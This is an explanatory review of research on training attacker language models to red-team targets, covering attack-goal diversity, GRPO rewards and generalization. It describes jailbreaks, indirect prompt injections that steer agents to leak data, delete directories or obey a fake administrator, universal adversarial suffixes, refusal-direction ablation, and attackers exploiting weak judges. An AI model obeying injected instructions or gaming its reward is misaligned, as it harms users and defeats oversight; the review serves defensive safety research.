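# Attack-goal diversity and the generalization of learned red-team policies

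## How an attacker model is trained, and what counts as an attack goal

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a real adversary does. People first red-teamed language models by hand, typing hostile prompts and noting which ones made the model misbehave. Developers now also train one language model, the attacker, to attack another, the target. They use reinforcement learning, in which the attacker tries many inputs and a program adjusts it to make the rewarded inputs more likely. Researchers call the trained attacker an attacker policy or red-team policy, where a "policy" is a rule that turns a situation into an action.

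*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published case, an attacker that OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. OpenAI then used the attacks to make GPT-5.6 more resistant.

Developers who train an attacker model must choose its attack goals, the specific misbehaviours it should try to cause, such as leaking a file or answering a prohibited request. Some developers train on a single goal and others on thousands, and it is unclear how much the choice matters. Some evidence favours many varied goals. Other results suggest that a handful is enough, or that the variety of attack methods and targets matters more than the number of goals.

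Most goals belong to one of two families, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is text that gets a model to follow instructions that conflict with those of its developer or user. The user types a direct injection, while an indirect one is in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* that injections allow a wider choice of goals, because jailbreak goals come from a list of prohibited content, whereas the goal of an injection can be anything the user did not want. Their harmless examples include getting a model to answer like a pirate.

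### One round of training

In another of their examples, the goal is to get an assistant to urge daily exercise on a user who asked about something else. The goal consists of an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge ("urges daily exercise"). A training round begins when the training program draws this goal from its set and puts the instruction in the attacker's prompt. The attacker writes an attack, such as a passage for a web page that the assistant is about to read. The assistant reads the page and answers its user. A judge, which may be a language model, a small classifier or a few lines of code, scores the answer against the criterion. The program then updates the attacker and draws a goal for the next round.

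*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes running this loop at an Australian bank against systems that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Each round drew four goals, and the attacker wrote twelve attacks for each. After 50 rounds it had made 2,400 attempts, which is few by the field's standards.

OpenAI's training loop has more parts. The program first draws an environment (a conversation, a set of files and a target) and then picks a goal that suits it. The attacker may try drafts on the target before it submits a final attack. If that attack breaks the rules on what a realistic adversary could edit, the reward is zero. The program also updates the target, so the two models train against each other. Because the goal has to suit the environment, a run with more environments will usually have more goals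 too, which makes it hard to separate the effect of more goals from the effect of more environments.

The judge can also make mistakes. Liu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the goal is to get a chocolate-cake recipe. The target replies with someone's email address and phone number instead, and the judge records a success. The target did misbehave, but the attacker was rewarded for one goal after achieving another. If the judge often makes this mistake, an attacker given fifty goals could in effect be trained on only one.

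### What the training maximizes

In symbols, the training looks for the attacker settings $\theta$ that maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid g)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim M(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,R(g, y)\,].$$

Here $D$ is the training set of goals, and $g$ is a goal drawn from it. The attacker policy $\pi_\theta$ writes an attack $x$ when given $g$, the target $M$ produces a response $y$, and $R$ is the judge's score. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the draws. If the judge returns 1 for success and 0 for failure, $J$ is the attack success rate per attempt, averaged over the training goals.

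This expression covers only goals in $D$, so any success on other goals is a by-product of training. The expression is also an average, so an attacker that always succeeds on half its goals and never on the other half scores the same as one that succeeds half the time on every goal.

Instead of training a policy, an attacker can run a new search for each goal. *Red-Bandit* (2025) formulates automated red teaming this way, as finding the prompt $p^*$ that draws the highest reward from the target. The search may use trial and error or make gradual changes to a string of characters. Wallace and colleagues note that the latter kind often needs access to the target's internals and a great many queries, and that its results transfer poorly to new models and settings. Training a policy takes more work at the start, but the policy can then write an attack for a new goal straight away. How well it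 generalizes depends on how good those attacks are.

The two approaches can overlap. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which tests methods for making a model's output express a chosen concept, trained a separate attacker for every combination of model, method and concept, each for 40 steps with 16 attempts per step. This is reinforcement learning, but because $D$ contains only one item, it functions as a search. That is a reasonable use of the training budget when the aim is to find out how badly a target can fail on one particular goal.

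### Learning from a group of attempts

Most recent attackers learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Older methods trained a second model to predict how much reward to expect, and compared each attempt with the prediction. GRPO drops that model. It samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the others. For an attempt with reward $r_i$, the advantage, meaning how strongly the update pushes towards or away from that attempt, is

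$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

The standard version also includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model's starting point.

Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks for the exercise goal and two succeed. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes the two successful attacks more probable and the six failures less probable. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that when rewards take only two values, a success's advantage is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Each success therefore changes the attacker more when successes are rarer. A lone success among eight attacks would have an advantage of about +2.65, while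 each of seven successes would have an advantage of only about +0.38.

If all eight attacks fail, every reward is zero and so is the mean, which makes every advantage zero. The attacker then learns nothing from the group, even if one of the attacks came very close. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) notes that any group with identical rewards contributes no gradient, so the attacker also learns nothing from a group of eight successes. If one attack in a hundred succeeds on a goal, about 92% of groups of eight would contain no success.

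There are partial remedies. Liu and colleagues have the judge give graded scores, so that a half-compliant answer scores higher than a flat refusal, and they discard groups whose rewards still do not differ. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group's mean with a fixed threshold, which lets the model learn from a group in which every attempt failed by making those attempts less likely.

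GRPO compares attacks only with other attacks on the same goal, so every goal needs several attempts. Liu and colleagues could have split their 48 attacks per round across 24 goals, with two attempts each, but the attacker would then almost never have succeeded on hard goals and had a success to learn from. With one attempt at each of 48 goals, it would have learned nothing. The number of goals in a training set can also overstate how much an attacker can learn from it, because goals on which the attacker always fails or always succeeds contribute no learning.

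### Four things that can vary

Papers on red teaming often describe their attacks as "diverse", which can mean at least four things. The table starts with an example attack, a passage on a web page that is disguised as an official notice and tells an assistant to urge daily exercise. Each row changes only one aspect of this attack.

| What varies | The changed attack |
|---|---|
| Goal | The same official notice now tells the assistant to answer like a pirate |
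| Strategy | The passage still asks for exercise advice, but presents it as part of a game |
| Wording | The same official notice about exercise, paraphrased |
| Target or environment | The same notice about exercise, in an email that a different assistant reads |

A new goal always changes a few words of the prompt, but goal and strategy can mostly be separated, which is enough to be useful. *Auto-RT* (2025) builds this separation into the attacker, using one model to invent a strategy and another to turn it into a specific prompt. Beutel and colleagues' attacker asked for a satirical opinion piece in pursuit of two quite different goals, so the pair would count as varied by goal but not by strategy.

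Studies differ in how finely they divide attack goals, so a comparison of their goal counts has to take this into account. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker at NVIDIA on fifteen goals. Some of these are closely related, such as "toxicity", "severe toxicity" and "insult". Another names a well-known jailbreak strategy, so it is partly a method and not purely an outcome. From the fifteen goals they generated 36,220 training prompts, using specific instances of each goal and ways of disguising the request. Beutel and colleagues, by contrast, wrote a separate goal and criterion for each of about 5,000 jailbreak examples. By NVIDIA's way of counting, those 5,000 goals would shrink to the number of kinds of harm they cover.

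### Broad and narrow exploits

A broad exploit works for many goals or on many targets, and a narrow one works for few. An exploit can be broad in one way but not the other. For example, it might extract almost anything from one model and nothing from the next. Wallace and colleagues report an exploit that worked reliably on a wide range of models. During training, their attacker began to write text that resembles the target's own reasoning, so that the target treats the planted instruction as part of that reasoning.

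A developer needs to know whether an attacker has found a broad or a narrow exploit, partly to decide what to repair. A broad exploit points to a general weakness and is urgent because anyone who discovers it can use it for many purposes. A narrow one may come from a gap in the training on a single topic. The difference also matters when the developer trains the target on the attacks. Wallace and colleagues warn that models trained on limited sets of attacks quickly overfit to their patterns and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

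A developer would most like to measure the target's worst-case vulnerability, the highest success rate that any attacker within a stated budget could reach on any goal in scope. An attacker model that has learned only narrow exploits can fail on a new goal for reasons that have little to do with the target's strength, and the developer may mistake its low success rate for evidence that the target is safe.

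An attacker policy can generalize by repeating one universal exploit, or by learning to probe each target and write a different narrow attack each time. Policies of these two kinds could have the same success rate but would require different defenses, because patching the universal exploit would stop only the first kind.

### From "anything offensive" to stated goals

The first well-known attackers of this type had no stated goals. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) attacked a DeepMind chatbot built on the company's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. They used another copy of Gopher to write opening questions, and a classifier to estimate how offensive each reply was. Before any attack training, 3.7% of half a million questions drew offensive replies. They then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning with the classifier's estimate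 as the reward, so any reply the classifier rated as offensive counted as a success.

The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This is an early case of mode collapse, in which an attacker converges on a few strategies and repeats them. Perez and colleagues had included a penalty to prevent this, but set it at its weakest level for that run. The collapse is hardly surprising, since the attacker could earn a high reward with one good question and didn't need to find a second. The exploit also looks narrow, as there is little reason to expect a question about invisibility to make the same chatbot reveal private data.

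Later designs give the attacker its goal. Beutel and colleagues include the goal in the attacker's prompt and use a separate reward criterion for each goal. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) trains an attacker to pursue a given goal over several conversation turns. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) draws harmful requests at random from a public collection at each training step. When it trains the attacker alone, it uses GPT-4.1 as both target and judge.

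Padmakumar and colleagues say that most researchers working on automated red teaming still do not state their goals in advance, so readers have to infer them from how the researchers measured success. They warn that an attacker trained against a general content-safety classifier might learn to elicit only profanity, even though the classifier can detect much else. They instead name their own goals and report an attack success rate for each one.

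## The case for many and varied attack goals

Perez and colleagues rewarded their attacker whenever the target model replied offensively, and the attacker settled on one question that reliably drew such replies. Researchers who favour many attack goals would expect this whenever the same reward applies in every round. If the goal changes from round to round and the reward depends on the goal, repeating one attack no longer reliably earns the reward. The attacker then has to learn to write an attack that suits each goal, and this skill should carry over to goals it has never seen.

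If a training set has $N$ equally frequent goals, and no single answer from the target can satisfy two of them, an attacker that ignores its goal can succeed in at most $1/N$ of rounds on average. That limit is 100% with one goal, 5% with twenty, and about 0.02% with the 4,664 goals that Beutel and colleagues used in one experiment. Real goals overlap (an insult is usually also toxic), so the true limit is higher, but it still falls quickly as goals are added. A few dozen clearly different goals should be enough to make ignoring the goal a poor strategy.

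One argument for training an attacker on thousands of goals is that targets refuse inconsistently. Beutel and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to explain one crime may still explain another, so an attacker with a single method will fail on some goals and need a second method to earn the reward there. A larger set should contain more of the goals that require a second method. Another argument is that more goals discourage memorization. An attacker with ten training goals could memorize one attack for each, which would be little help with an eleventh. With thousands of goals, learning a general rule is easier than memorizing a separate attack for each.

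However, an attacker can also satisfy a reward that depends on the goal by pasting each goal into a fixed template. If the template works widely, it is a broad exploit, but the attacker would still have only one strategy. We therefore need to check both whether many goals make the attacks depend on the goal and whether they make the strategies more varied.

### Where thousands of goals come from

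Every goal needs a judge that can check whether the target did that specific thing, and writing thousands of judges by hand would take too much work. Beutel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write the goals for their prompt-injection experiment. They gave it a couple of examples and asked for 200 more, with separate requests for phrases to repeat, questions to answer, links or images to include, and styles to answer in. For jailbreaks, they took requests that human red-teamers had already tried on a model and had a language model write a goal and a criterion for each. They instructed the model to make the criterion specific. A criterion such as "explains how to commit a crime" would count an answer about the wrong crime as a success.

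The criterion then becomes a yes/no question to a judge model, such as "Does this text urge daily exercise?", and the reward is the probability the judge assigns to "yes". Beutel and colleagues call this a rule-based reward. It works for any goal that can be put into words. This matters most for injections, because no general classifier can recognise a successful one. Answering in pirate speech, for example, is a failure if the instruction came from a web page but not if it came from the user.

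Padmakumar and colleagues use a longer version, where a large model writes five yes/no questions for each goal. The same model also suggests 100 specific examples of the goal and 20 ways to disguise the request. Every training prompt includes one example and one disguise, so the attacker receives a suggested strategy along with its goal.

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, found a way to collect goals with much less effort. They wanted to train an attacker, which they call an investigator, to produce a prompt for almost any behaviour. Some of their goals are exact strings that the target should output, and others are descriptions that a judge model checks. They took about 110,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, recorded how the target (Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model) answered each one, and trained the attacker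 to produce the prompt from the answer. Collecting these pairs only requires running the target, and every answer becomes a goal with a known solution.

This first stage teaches the attacker roughly what kind of prompt leads to what kind of answer. In the second stage, the attacker writes several prompts for each goal. The training program compares them in pairs by how likely each makes the desired answer, then trains the attacker to prefer the better prompt in each pair, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Li and colleagues describe the whole process as moving the work of search into training, where the attacker learns a general map from goals to prompts.

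Wallace and colleagues get their variety by converting OpenAI's large existing collection of ordinary tasks, used to train its production models, into attack environments. Typically, the target starts on a task for a user, such as searching the web to prepare a document. The training program interrupts it at a chosen point and lets the attacker edit one thing the target is about to read, such as a search result, the body of an email, a calendar entry or a local file, before the target continues. The attacker's goal might be to make the target send out simulated private data or delete a directory. The target earns its reward by ignoring the injection and finishing the user's task.

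The same conversion works for web browsing, email and calendar services, programming, and software functions that outside developers define. In some environments the attacker has an image generator and must submit a picture, such as an altered receipt. If the picture replaces something the target needs, it must preserve the facts in the original so the user's task remains solvable.

Jailbreak environments start from user conversations, which the attacker tries to steer towards a prohibited request. A judge scores how close the target comes to a maximally harmful answer. Wallace and colleagues reject attacks that already contain the harmful content and only ask the target to rework it, because the user would learn nothing new from the answer. They also reject attacks that do not look like a plausible conversation.

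Converting tasks is attractive in practice because OpenAI can turn each new kind of work it adds to its production training into new places to attack.

### Whether the attacker learns to read the goal

Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with attackers about the size of GPT-3.5, in two experiments with different rewards. In the injection experiment, they measured success only by each goal's own criterion. On 1,102 held-out goals, a prompted but untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, and the trained versions succeeded in 32% to 42%. The trained attackers must therefore have been using the goals in their prompts.

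In the jailbreak experiment, Beutel and colleagues measured success by averaging two scores, one from the goal's criterion and one from OpenAI's general classifier for harmful content. They compared their attackers with one rewarded only through the general classifier, much as Perez and colleagues had done, and with a "curiosity" attacker that also lost reward for attacks resembling its recent ones. The success rates below are shares of attempts, and a higher diversity score means the attacks differ more in meaning.

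| Attacker | Harmful according to the general classifier | Achieved the stated goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| General classifier only | 96% | 0% | 0.02 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 1% | 0.08 |
| Goal criteria, one attempt per goal | 89% | 15% | 0.11 |
| Goal criteria, several attempts per goal | 86% | 3% | 0.15 |
| The same, with a reward for varied style | 79% | 3% | 0.14 |

The first row shows the result that the argument implies for a single reward. In Beutel and colleagues' published examples, this attacker generates exactly the same question whether the goal is to justify running someone over or to start a quarrel.

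The other rows don't fit the argument well. These attackers had 5,000 training goals, each with its own criterion, and still mostly ignored them. Beutel and colleagues think the combined reward was too hard to satisfy, so the attackers often satisfied only the general classifier. An attacker could earn up to half of the success score without using the goal, which was evidently enough to sustain this behavior. The number of goals in the prompts seems to matter little if attackers can score more easily by ignoring them.

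The goals did make the attacks more varied, mainly by supplying thousands of different example attacks to start from. Each goal came with a crude example, and the attacker earned more reward if its first attempt stayed close to that example in meaning. When Beutel and colleagues tested the parts of the reward separately, with one run per version, this similarity reward accounted for most of the added diversity. With the goal criteria alone, the attacker performed much like the one trained only on the general classifier.

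Li and colleagues' experiment with harmful sentences is a cleaner test of whether an attacker can learn to use its goal. The target had to output an exact sentence, such as a threat, so an attack that ignored the goal would almost never work. Taking the best of 25 attempts per sentence, the attacker succeeded on 2.6% of 574 test sentences after the first stage of training and 98.8% after the second. An attacker with only a billion parameters reached 100%, which suggests that the strategy it had to learn was simple.

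The attacker had learned a simple strategy, which was to order the target to repeat a sentence and fill in whichever sentence the goal required. This is the template loophole. Beutel and colleagues' injection attacker did something similar when it had only one attempt per goal in training. The attacks printed in the paper are nearly all the same polite request with a different goal inserted. Training on thousands of goals taught both attackers to use the goal, but each could do so with a single strategy.

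### Rewarding attacks for being different

Both groups dealt with this by changing the reward. Beutel and colleagues let the attacker make five attempts at each goal during training. After each attempt a message reports whether it succeeded and whether it was too similar to earlier ones, and asks for a new attack. From the second attempt on, the reward includes a term for difference:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\ \text{sim}\big(\phi(x_t), \phi(x_T)\big).$$

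Here $x_T$ is the current attack and $x_t$ an earlier one. The function $\phi$ turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and "sim" measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. Because of the maximum, an attack that copies even one earlier attack scores badly.

In the version that rewards varied style, $\phi$ also removes the embedding directions for the attack goals, so what remains mostly reflects how the attack is written. The reward multiplies the difference term by the success and length terms, so an attack that does badly on any of them gets a lower reward. The length term was added because the attackers had made their attacks look more varied by adding arbitrary text.

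For jailbreaks, the style reward raised a separate measure of style diversity from 0.31 to 0.48, while the success rate measured by the general classifier fell from 89% to 79%. For injections, style diversity rose from 0.56 to 0.62, which is within the variation between runs. The jailbreak gain also came with a drop in the share of attempts that achieved the stated goal, from 15% to 3% (see the table above). Some of the extra variety came from attempts that drifted off the subject. For example, one attacker given the goal about running someone over was asking about tax fraud by its tenth attempt.

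Li and colleagues train a series of attackers instead. Each one starts from the same first-stage model and loses reward for writing prompts that its predecessors would have written. For a goal $y$, which here is the text the target should produce, attacker number $i$ maximizes

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p_M(y \mid x) - \lambda \log p_{i-1}(x \mid y).$$

The first term is high when the prompt $x$ makes the target $M$ likely to produce $y$. The second term subtracts more when the earlier attackers, on average, were likely to write $x$ for this goal, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Once the first attacker has learned to tell the target to repeat $y$, the penalty lowers the score for that instruction, so the next attacker has to find a different kind of prompt. In an experiment with ordinary web text, later attackers learned to open with a table of relevant facts or a passage that leads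 naturally into the desired text. Li and colleagues call the method Frank–Wolfe, after the optimization algorithm it is equivalent to.

On the harmful sentences, four attackers trained this way each succeeded on at least 95% of the goals. Together they reached 97.7%, about the same as the first alone. The entropy of the prompts, a measure of how spread out an attacker's choices are, rose from 0.107 for the first attacker to 3.416 for the four combined. All four had the same 5,000 training goals, so the penalty produced the additional strategies.

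When the goal was to make the target endorse common misconceptions, pooling the attempts of three attackers raised the success rate to 93%, from about 85% for the best single attacker. Li and colleagues infer that different strategies suit different goals, which would support the argument about inconsistent refusals. But the pool had 75 attempts at each goal, compared with 25 for a single attacker, and the extra attempts alone would have raised the success rate.

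Padmakumar and colleagues found that reinforcement learning did not make attacks more diverse. They measured how similar each attacker's successful attacks on the same goal were. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers, even though the training prompts suggested many disguises. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more varied attacks.

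They then rewarded the attacker for attacks that differed from the untrained model's. In one setting, this increased both diversity and success on held-out goals but slightly reduced success on the training goals. In another, training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. They ran each setting once, so it is unclear how often either result would recur.

Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's attacks are highly diverse even within a single environment, but they base this on reading the attacks and give no measurement. They credit a varied set of targets, not varied goals, with preventing mode collapse.

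### How far the skill carries

A high success rate on held-out goals is stronger evidence of generalization when those goals are unlike the training goals. Li and colleagues' test goals are very close to their training goals. To produce the 5,000 training goals for each jailbreak task, they repeatedly showed a model three examples from the test set and asked for more like them. Their attacker succeeded on 98% to 100% of 50 harmful requests, which shows that it can handle new instances of familiar goals but is little evidence that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

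Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on models that the attacker had not trained against. Attacks written for the small Llama model worked for 98% of the 50 harmful requests on a larger Llama model, up to 28% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then repeated the first stage of training with synthetic conversations in place of real ones, which should contain no jailbreaks written by people. The rate fell to 88% on the larger Llama model, at most 8% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude. The attack goals were the same in both cases, so much of the transfer to commercial models must have come from the conversations used in the first stage, before the attacker was given any harmful goal.

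Beutel and colleagues' injection test goes a little further. The held-out goals came from the same generator as the training goals, but the attacker, trained on web pages, had to plant its injections in the output of software functions.

Padmakumar and colleagues trained on fifteen goals, most of them forms of offensive speech, and held out goals that concern technical output, such as malware, control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and code that relies on nonexistent software packages. In training, a language model scored the answers using the generated questions. For the held-out goals, they used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The detectors are ordinary programs that mostly search for patterns in the text, so exploiting the quirks of the training judge would not help an attacker on the held-out goals.

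The average share of successful attacks on the training goals rose from 33.89% for the untrained model to 85% for the attacker that did best in validation. On the held-out goals, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35% for the same attacker and to 37.8% for another that had trained against a different target. Both attackers therefore generalized to a new family of goals, but their gains there were only 8 and 17 percentage points, compared with the first attacker's gain of 51 on the training goals.

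The change of judge makes this gap hard to interpret. On some held-out goals, the success rate was zero before and after training because the automatically written prompts had changed the goal, so the attacker was pursuing something the detector did not look for. For a data leak through an image link, the prompts did not make clear that the output had to be an image. The malware detector missed code in some programming languages and could count a harmless fragment as a success. These errors can push the measured success rate in either direction.

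The timing of the gains is more suggestive. Success on the training goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker was overfitting to its fifteen training goals after the first pass. If so, more goals might have helped, but so might more examples of the same goals or stopping training sooner.

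GPT-Red has had the most demanding tests. Wallace and colleagues took scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people attacked AI agents through the material the agents read. The goals and environments differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The researchers replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 wrote against GPT-5.1. With one attempt and no access to the target, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human red-teamers. It did better when it could try out drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did best. InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites OpenAI figures that probably refer to this comparison, in which GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%.

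GPT-5.5 is the more informative comparison because GPT-Red started training as a copy of it. When both can test their drafts, the gap between them is a fair measure of what the training added. The target was less new to GPT-Red than the scenarios were, since GPT-Red had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models.

Another test changed the harness, the software that gives the attacker its tools and passes its attacks to the target. GPT-Red had to extract data from a coding agent in ten held-out scenarios. It could choose which scenario to attack next and use what it learned from one in another. Over three runs per model, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easier scenarios and then stalled, while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks.

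The last test used a real vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that Andon Labs built. The agent talks to customers, sets prices and orders stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. They set it three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, have the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by posing as a trusted administrator.

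Wallace and colleagues add that these results do not show that GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that it misses. The competition test cannot rule this out, because people supplied its scenarios and GPT-Red only had to fill in the attack.

### The comparison that is missing

Attackers trained on many goals can succeed on goals outside their training. It is unclear whether the number of goals explains this, because none of these four studies, even in its appendices, changes that number while keeping everything else the same. Beutel and colleagues vary the parts of the reward, and Li and colleagues vary the length of training, the size of the attacker and the data for its first stage. Padmakumar and colleagues vary the target, the judge, the reward values and the number of passes. Wallace and colleagues compare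 one target with many, and frozen attackers with trained ones.

Each study combined its goals with something else that could explain the result. Beutel and colleagues paired their goals with example attacks, and Padmakumar and colleagues paired theirs with suggested disguises. GPT-Red also had new environments, a population of targets and a great deal of computing power.

A pilot experiment by Padmakumar and colleagues comes closest to the missing comparison. Before training on fifteen goals, they trained separate attackers on each of three technical goals. These attackers usually became more successful at their own goal, but their attacks were simpler and exploited the judge more often than those of the later fifteen-goal attacker. The malware attacker, for instance, learned to make vague requests for a script, which succeeded because the detector only checked whether the answer contained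 code. Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort after training on fifteen goals.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding goals, because the judge changed as well. The pattern-matching detectors rewarded the single-goal attackers, while a language model with a list of questions rewarded the fifteen-goal attacker. An attacker rewarded by a detector that accepts any code will learn to ask for any code, however many other goals are in the training set.

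The number of goals may also be the wrong thing to count. Wallace and colleagues include Beutel and colleagues' work among earlier efforts that they describe as using prompted attackers or training on "narrow goals with few environments". Beutel and colleagues had thousands of goals, but many of the injection goals differed only slightly, such as in which trivia question to answer. A few hundred goals from different kinds of work might therefore be more useful than 5,000 from one generator.

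A proper test would train copies of one attacker on 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 goals from the same pool, with the same target, judge, strategy hints and total number of attempts, then test them all on a family of goals that none had seen. If extra goals help only by stopping the attacker from ignoring the goal it is given, success on the new family should level off after a few dozen training goals. The case for training on thousands of goals holds only if success keeps rising beyond that point.

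## The case that a few goals are enough

An attacker's success on new goals might level off long before it has trained on a few dozen, and perhaps after only one. This would happen if the target refused all harmful requests through the same internal mechanism. An attack that defeated the mechanism for one goal would defeat it for most others, and the attacker would learn little from further training goals.

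A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose that each goal $g$ triggers refusal with a strength $h(g)$, that a strategy $s$ weakens refusal by an amount $b(s)$, and that the target refuses whenever

$$h(g) - b(s) > c,$$

where $c$ is a fixed threshold. A strategy that succeeds on one goal then also succeeds on every goal that triggers refusal less strongly, so one training goal is enough if it is among the hardest. If the target has several separate mechanisms, the strategy must get past every one that the goal triggers, and the attacker needs roughly one hard goal for each. The number of goals worth training on would therefore depend on how many mechanisms the target has. A thousand goals that all trigger the same mechanism would be worth little more than the hardest of them.

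### Evidence for a shared mechanism

The best-known evidence comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Each layer of a language model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, its activations. Arditi and colleagues averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction in the space of possible activations. They then removed this direction from the model's activations $x$:

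$$x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r},$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction scaled to length one. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless instructions.

Later research found that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who showed that many directions can control refusal. It also cites Zhao and colleagues, who found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. A jailbreak can therefore stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful.

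Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. Some kinds involved harmful requests, such as hate speech or help with crimes, and others involved requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed considerably, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including benign ones.

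Removing a direction had less uniform effects. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still refused about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible ones. This weakens the claim that all refusals share one mechanism more than it weakens the argument about attack goals, because a jailbreaker has no reason to overcome most of the refusals that remained.

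Models that accept images show a similar pattern. Adding an image to a harmful request can get such a model to answer when it would otherwise refuse. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) computed the direction in the model's activations that leads from refused requests to answered ones. They measured how far an image had moved the activations along this direction and subtracted that movement if it was large enough.

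Wei and colleagues estimated the direction from one category of harm at a time and tested it on the other four. Without the defense, between 77% and 92% of harmful requests in each category succeeded on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. With a direction from a different category, between 4% and 25% succeeded. Financial harm had the highest remaining rates, but the direction used in the main experiments did no better there. The images therefore exploited largely the same weakness in all five categories.

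In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) trained the target itself, using reinforcement learning to reward two small open models for harmful answers. Each training set contained only eight requests, all from one category, such as deception or security risks. The resulting models complied across 16 categories, with an average harmfulness of about 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, and were only slightly more harmful in the category they had trained on. The main exception was the model trained on privacy violations. Kabir and Tiganj did not repeat the training runs to check how much the results vary.

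These last two experiments are only indirect evidence about attackers. Wei and colleagues edited the target's activations, and Kabir and Tiganj changed its weights. An attacker who can only write prompts can do neither. Even if a target has a single refusal mechanism, there may be no prompt that disables it for every goal, or reinforcement learning may never find one.

### Attacks learned from one or a few goals

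More direct evidence comes from attacks that work on goals they were not made for. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a search for suffixes, strings of usually nonsensical text that a user adds to the end of a harmful question. The search repeatedly makes small changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the target model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. A universal suffix works for many questions.

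In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) learned each suffix from a single question. Their search concentrates on the words of the desired answer that the target is least likely to produce. These words mostly set the answer's format, such as the start of a list of steps, and have little to do with the topic, which may explain why the suffixes also work on other topics.

Wang and Qi tried 100 of these suffixes on 100 questions each. Against Llama 2 7B, 30 of the suffixes succeeded on more than 80% of unseen questions, and the best one they print succeeded on 96%. With Zou and colleagues' search, only 9 of 100 suffixes passed 80%. A single goal can therefore produce a broad exploit. However, Llama 2 is an old model, and the test prompts included an extra instruction that encouraged it to agree.

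Wang and Qi also learned suffixes from five questions at once. The share of suffixes in the group that generalized best rose from 36% to 40% on Llama 2, which could be chance, and from 15% to 31% on Mistral 7B. This is close to the comparison missing from the studies of trained attackers, but it tests a search rather than a trained attacker, and only up to five goals. The results suggest that a few goals can be noticeably better than one.

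More goals also help a developer choose among exploits. Most of the single-question suffixes scored below 80%, and an attacker can identify the broad ones only by trying them on other questions. A developer might therefore need dozens of goals to identify a broad exploit, even if one goal is enough to produce it.

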